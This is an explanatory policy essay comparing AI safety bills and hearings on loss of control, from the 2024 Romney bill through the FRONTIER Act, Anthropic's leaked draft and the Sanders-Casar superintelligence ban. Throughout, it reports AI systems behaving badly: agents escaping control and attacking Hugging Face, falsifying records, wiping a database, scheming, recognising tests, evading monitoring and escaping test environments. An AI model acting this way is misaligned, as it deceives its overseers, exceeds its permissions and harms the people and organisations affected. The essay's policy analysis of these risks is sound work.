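In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a common way of singling out the most powerful ones. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to test it for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A new office in the Commerce Department would then have had up to 90 days to review the results, and could have forbidden the release if the safeguards were too weak.

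The tests would have compared what a person could do with and without the model. That is a sensible way to measure misuse, but it doesn't measure what a model might do unasked. The bill also barred the office from requiring tests for any other kind of risk. In a press release, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the sponsors said the office would help defend models against misuse by foreign adversaries. The office could have considered misalignment only in a study of "unforeseen challenges" that it would carry out every two years. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the bill as defunct because it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

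Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, took a much wider view of the danger in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which they introduced that September. The bill lists seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario", and a system has to meet only one of them to qualify. Some are serious, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism or pursuing goals the operators did not intend. But a system also qualifies if it merely deviates from its operators' rules. That would include the coding agent that wiped a company's database and a railway's chatbot that gave out recipes after being told to discuss only train times.

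Hawley and Blumenthal use this broad definition mainly to decide what the government should measure. The Energy Department would test models above the same 10^26 threshold and estimate how likely each was to escape control, deceive its operators or cause other harm. Such a broad definition would be a poor trigger for emergency powers, but it suits testing because small failures are useful evidence for these estimates.

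The bill's definition of superintelligence is stricter. A system must work by itself for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could circumvent human control. A highly capable system with no plausible way to escape oversight would not qualify. The definition therefore includes the idea that an AI can endanger its own builders.

The bill would require developers to take part in the testing and hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day and could not release its model. The duty would begin when a company takes steps to start a training run, so it could apply to a model that no customer has used. But the bill would not stop a developer that took part from releasing a model that had failed every test. The Energy Secretary would instead send Congress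 recommendations for permanent rules and draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, which could include nationalisation.

Romney and his colleagues had proposed a strong power over a narrow danger, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a thorough study of a broad one. The Senate referred the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to the Commerce Committee on the day they introduced it, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, shows no action after that.

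In December 2025, Congress included a provision on AGI in the annual act that authorises defence spending. It requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026 to study systems that approach or reach AGI, including those of rival countries. The committee must propose a policy for adopting such systems and reducing their risks, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The provision does not limit what the Pentagon or its suppliers may build.

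### The FRONTIER Act

The main AI safety bill before Congress in late 2026 was the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

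The bill would require the largest developers to hire independent evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluators would report at least every six months and have to cover models that a company uses only internally. All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control of a model.

California's law, which did not cover the Hugging Face breach, counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act might have required OpenAI to tell the government in late May 2026, when its staff first saw an agent reach the internet without permission. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that one agent on an improvised message board did not qualify. A regulator would need to clarify what the term covers before the next incident.

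Obernolte and Trahan would accept a catastrophic risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. Regulators use similar reasoning for medicines and dams. But for a permanent loss of control, the decision would depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate, so a developer could justify nearly any release by assuming the probability is low.

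Two other provisions weaken the bill as a protection against misalignment. Officials could raise the computing threshold by regulation but could not lower it, even though developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computing. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A company would have to consider whether its model might escape from its own laboratory, but not whether it might escape during a lawful military operation. Supporters of the weapon framing expect the military to use the most powerful systems, so this is a large exception.

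### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft used the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, and listed a model escaping its developer's control alongside bioweapons and cyberattacks. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

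Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or to independent evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

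Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved. The Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk after a contract dispute, and an official who could block any model at will might use that power to punish a company. Hashim thinks this experience explains the draft. The imminence requirement is harder to defend. It suits cases where a terrorist is about to use a model, because investigators might find the plan. But a misaligned system might give no sign that harm was close, especially if it behaved well when it recognised a test. Congress could protect developers from arbitrary orders by allowing a short emergency suspension and giving a court a few weeks to review it.

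Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research, all relevant to loss of control. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After several days of criticism, the company said its wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

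### A ban on superintelligence

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to slow AI down by halting the building of data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presented the halt as a pause to protect humanity. In September Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

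Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, unveiled their bill on 23 September. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that either can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or is capable of planning and carrying out the "disempowerment of humanity". Nobody could develop or deploy such a system. Companies that tried would face dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that Sanders and Casar compare to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They use the nuclear analogy to support a ban, whereas people who frame AI as a weapon use it to argue for building the technology before rivals do.

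Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban superintelligence and systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify themselves or help design weapons of mass destruction. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

Intervening early makes sense if superintelligence could arrive too suddenly for anyone to stop it, but the bill's definitions are broad. They include systems that match people across many tasks, which are closer to what most writers call AGI. On the day Sanders announced the plan, OpenAI released Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as AGI. Existing models can also deceive people, as OpenAI's agents did when they falsified records. Read literally, the bill might therefore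 ban products already on sale. Casar said it would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs.

Some people who share the sponsors' fears did not endorse the ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would take effect without one.

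The proposals differ most in what would have to happen before the government could act.

| Proposal | Danger | Trigger | Who may act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Romney and colleagues (2024)** | Weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks | Release of a model above 10^26 | Commerce Department may forbid release | Lapsed |
| **Hawley and Blumenthal (2025)** | Loss of control, deception, weaponisation and social harms | Training above 10^26 | Energy Department tests and advises | No known action since referral to committee |
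| **Defence act for 2026** | AGI, including rivals' AGI | None | Pentagon committee advises | Law |
| **FRONTIER Act (2026)** | Mass harm from weapons, unsupervised crimes or evading control | Size of model and developer | Licensed evaluators and Commerce Department | Introduced, not known to have passed |
| **Anthropic's draft (2026)** | Mass harm from bioweapons, cyberattacks or escape | Imminent risk | Federal court, if Commerce Department asks | Not known to have been introduced |
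| **Sanders and Casar (2026)** | Superintelligence and its precursors | Development itself | New federal department | Unveiled, not known to have passed |

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, as Romney's did.

### The hearing of September 2026

A week after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs held a hearing on the attack on Hugging Face. The hearing was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). The agents belonged to an American company that had lost track of them, although the title suggests a foreign attacker. Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify.

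Hawley treated the incident mainly as a matter of liability. Liu quotes him summarizing the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said existing law offered some remedies but that a clear statute would be better, because criminal law usually depends on human intent. He suggested strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so his rule might not have covered it.

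Liability appeals to conservatives because courts would enforce it without a new regulator. It fits the general-purpose framing, in which AI is a product whose makers should pay for defects. Another witness, Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity company Dragos, gave an example that also fits that framing. An attacker had used AI to try thousands of passwords on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. But Gaudette warned that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

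Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, was more worried that developers would soon be unable to follow their models' reasoning. He said models already schemed, knowingly deceiving people while pursuing other goals. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could not interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, because researchers had already found an OpenAI model reasoning partly in a language they could not fully understand. He knew of no reliable solution, since people who used another model to translate would have to trust that model.

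Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued that AI endangers its builders. In his opening statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he estimated a roughly 50% chance that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. They might then run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Human staff would resemble a board of directors that relies on explanations from the company it oversees. He expected misalignment to become harder to detect because models increasingly recognise tests, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and their hacking skills could help them destroy evidence.

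Kokotajlo asked the government to require far more openness from AI companies, and to make them move computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. Outsiders could judge this plan by its results, since progress towards automated research should visibly slow. But a regulator would have to distinguish research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer, and the same experiment can do both.

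### "We're not going to see China pause"

The senators agreed that the incidents were serious, but not on whether the United States could risk slowing down. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because China might not impose similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican, wanted better safeguards but opposed a pause. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said.

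Gallego replied that China had severely restricted the internet and social media, and asked why such a government would "allow AI rogue agents to go crazy" in an economy and society it controlled so closely.

Gallego's argument is persuasive about what Chinese leaders want. A party that censors private messages has an obvious interest in software that obeys. But OpenAI also wanted its agents to obey, and that did not make them do so. China could also restrict what agents do at home while its developers kept training stronger models. The argument makes it more plausible that China would agree to limit AI, but does not show that it would do so without an agreement.

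Ernst's objection applies only to the United States stopping alone, and most of what the witnesses requested did not require it to stop. Hobbhahn wanted independent tests throughout development and better monitoring. Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage. These measures might slow American developers slightly, but the China argument justifies rejecting them only if a small delay would be decisive.

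The House committee on competition with China had discussed the same problem more than a year earlier, at a hearing on 25 June 2025 called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The title reflected the weapon framing, but several members asked about control. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. Jill Tokuda, another Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an AI system that everyone would then have to deal with. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, distinguished commercial and military competition, which he thought America should win, from a race to superintelligence that could leave both countries worse off.

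Unlike the members in 2025, who were discussing a possibility, the senators in 2026 had an actual attack to discuss. The earlier hearing also shows that legislators can worry about both China and loss of control. In September 2026, Krishnamoorthi's successor, Ro Khanna, said America urgently needed an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

Still, legislators moved unevenly from one concern to the other. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, members of both parties focused on keeping advanced chips from China. IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reports support for three bills to tighten export controls.

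### What changed legislators' minds

Loss of control appeared in legislation before the incidents of 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal defined it in a bill they introduced ten months before the attack on Hugging Face, and California's governor signed a law that mentions it on the same day. Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft of the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, before the attack, and parts of the final text closely follow California's law. Researchers' warnings had evidently persuaded some legislators without a dramatic accident.

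The incidents attracted more senior politicians and made the issue urgent. In September Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing on AI for all senators. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to make AI a priority. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the attack. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that no speaker from a leading AI company was on the programme.

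The companies' admissions were probably as persuasive as the attack itself. Sanders argued that if AI leaders acknowledged they were losing control, letting them build more advanced systems would be irresponsible. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Legislators who wanted restrictions could now cite statements by the executives who would have to follow them.

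New proposals also dealt directly with agents. One bipartisan House bill, known as the "kill switch" bill, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Ted Lieu, a Democratic co-sponsor, said that if people could not turn off rogue AI, they might as well move to a Pacific island and "wait for the apocalypse". A shutdown requirement addresses loss of control more directly than most other bills, but it works only if somebody notices the problem and decides to act. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal agency would publish guidelines for using agents safely. Common Dreams points out that compliance would be voluntary.

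In October Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Senate's military cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to Jay Clayton, the head of the new Super Intelligence Force, and to the White House science adviser. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*, they wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. That figure includes behaviour much milder than break-ins. The letter, which was not binding, asked for faster work on safety standards and more independent testing, including at national laboratories. The signature of a senator responsible for military cybersecurity shows that concern had spread beyond those who want to stop AI development.

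Republican leaders still cited competition with China as a reason against new AI laws, and their statements were unusually pure examples of the weapon framing. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said of the competition that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

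Ordinary politics also affected legislators' response. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported in mid-September that the House had only four legislative days left before members left to campaign for the midterms. In addition, AI falls under many committees, which rarely act together. Even a legislator convinced of the danger could therefore have no bill to vote on.

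### Binding law in Europe, Britain and the states

The European Union has the strongest binding rules. Its AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills. The preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks, and the code of practice names loss of control. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. It can also have a model withdrawn from the European market.

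Like Obernolte and Trahan, European legislators made an exception for the state, so the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act also exempts much research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far it would cover an escape during an internal test, such as OpenAI's.

Britain had the AI Security Institute but no comparable law by the end of 2025. The Labour government promised in 2024 to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but then postponed its bill. In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians supported a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. One of them, former defence secretary Des Browne, compared the danger of superintelligence to that of nuclear war.

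In the United States, the binding rules for AI developers come from the states, chiefly California, New York and Illinois. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override those states' frontier AI laws. Replacing them would be worthwhile if the federal law were stronger and officials could update it, and the FRONTIER Act largely meets both conditions. Anthropic's draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. If Congress passed the leaked draft unchanged, Americans could have less legal protection against a loss of control than they have now.
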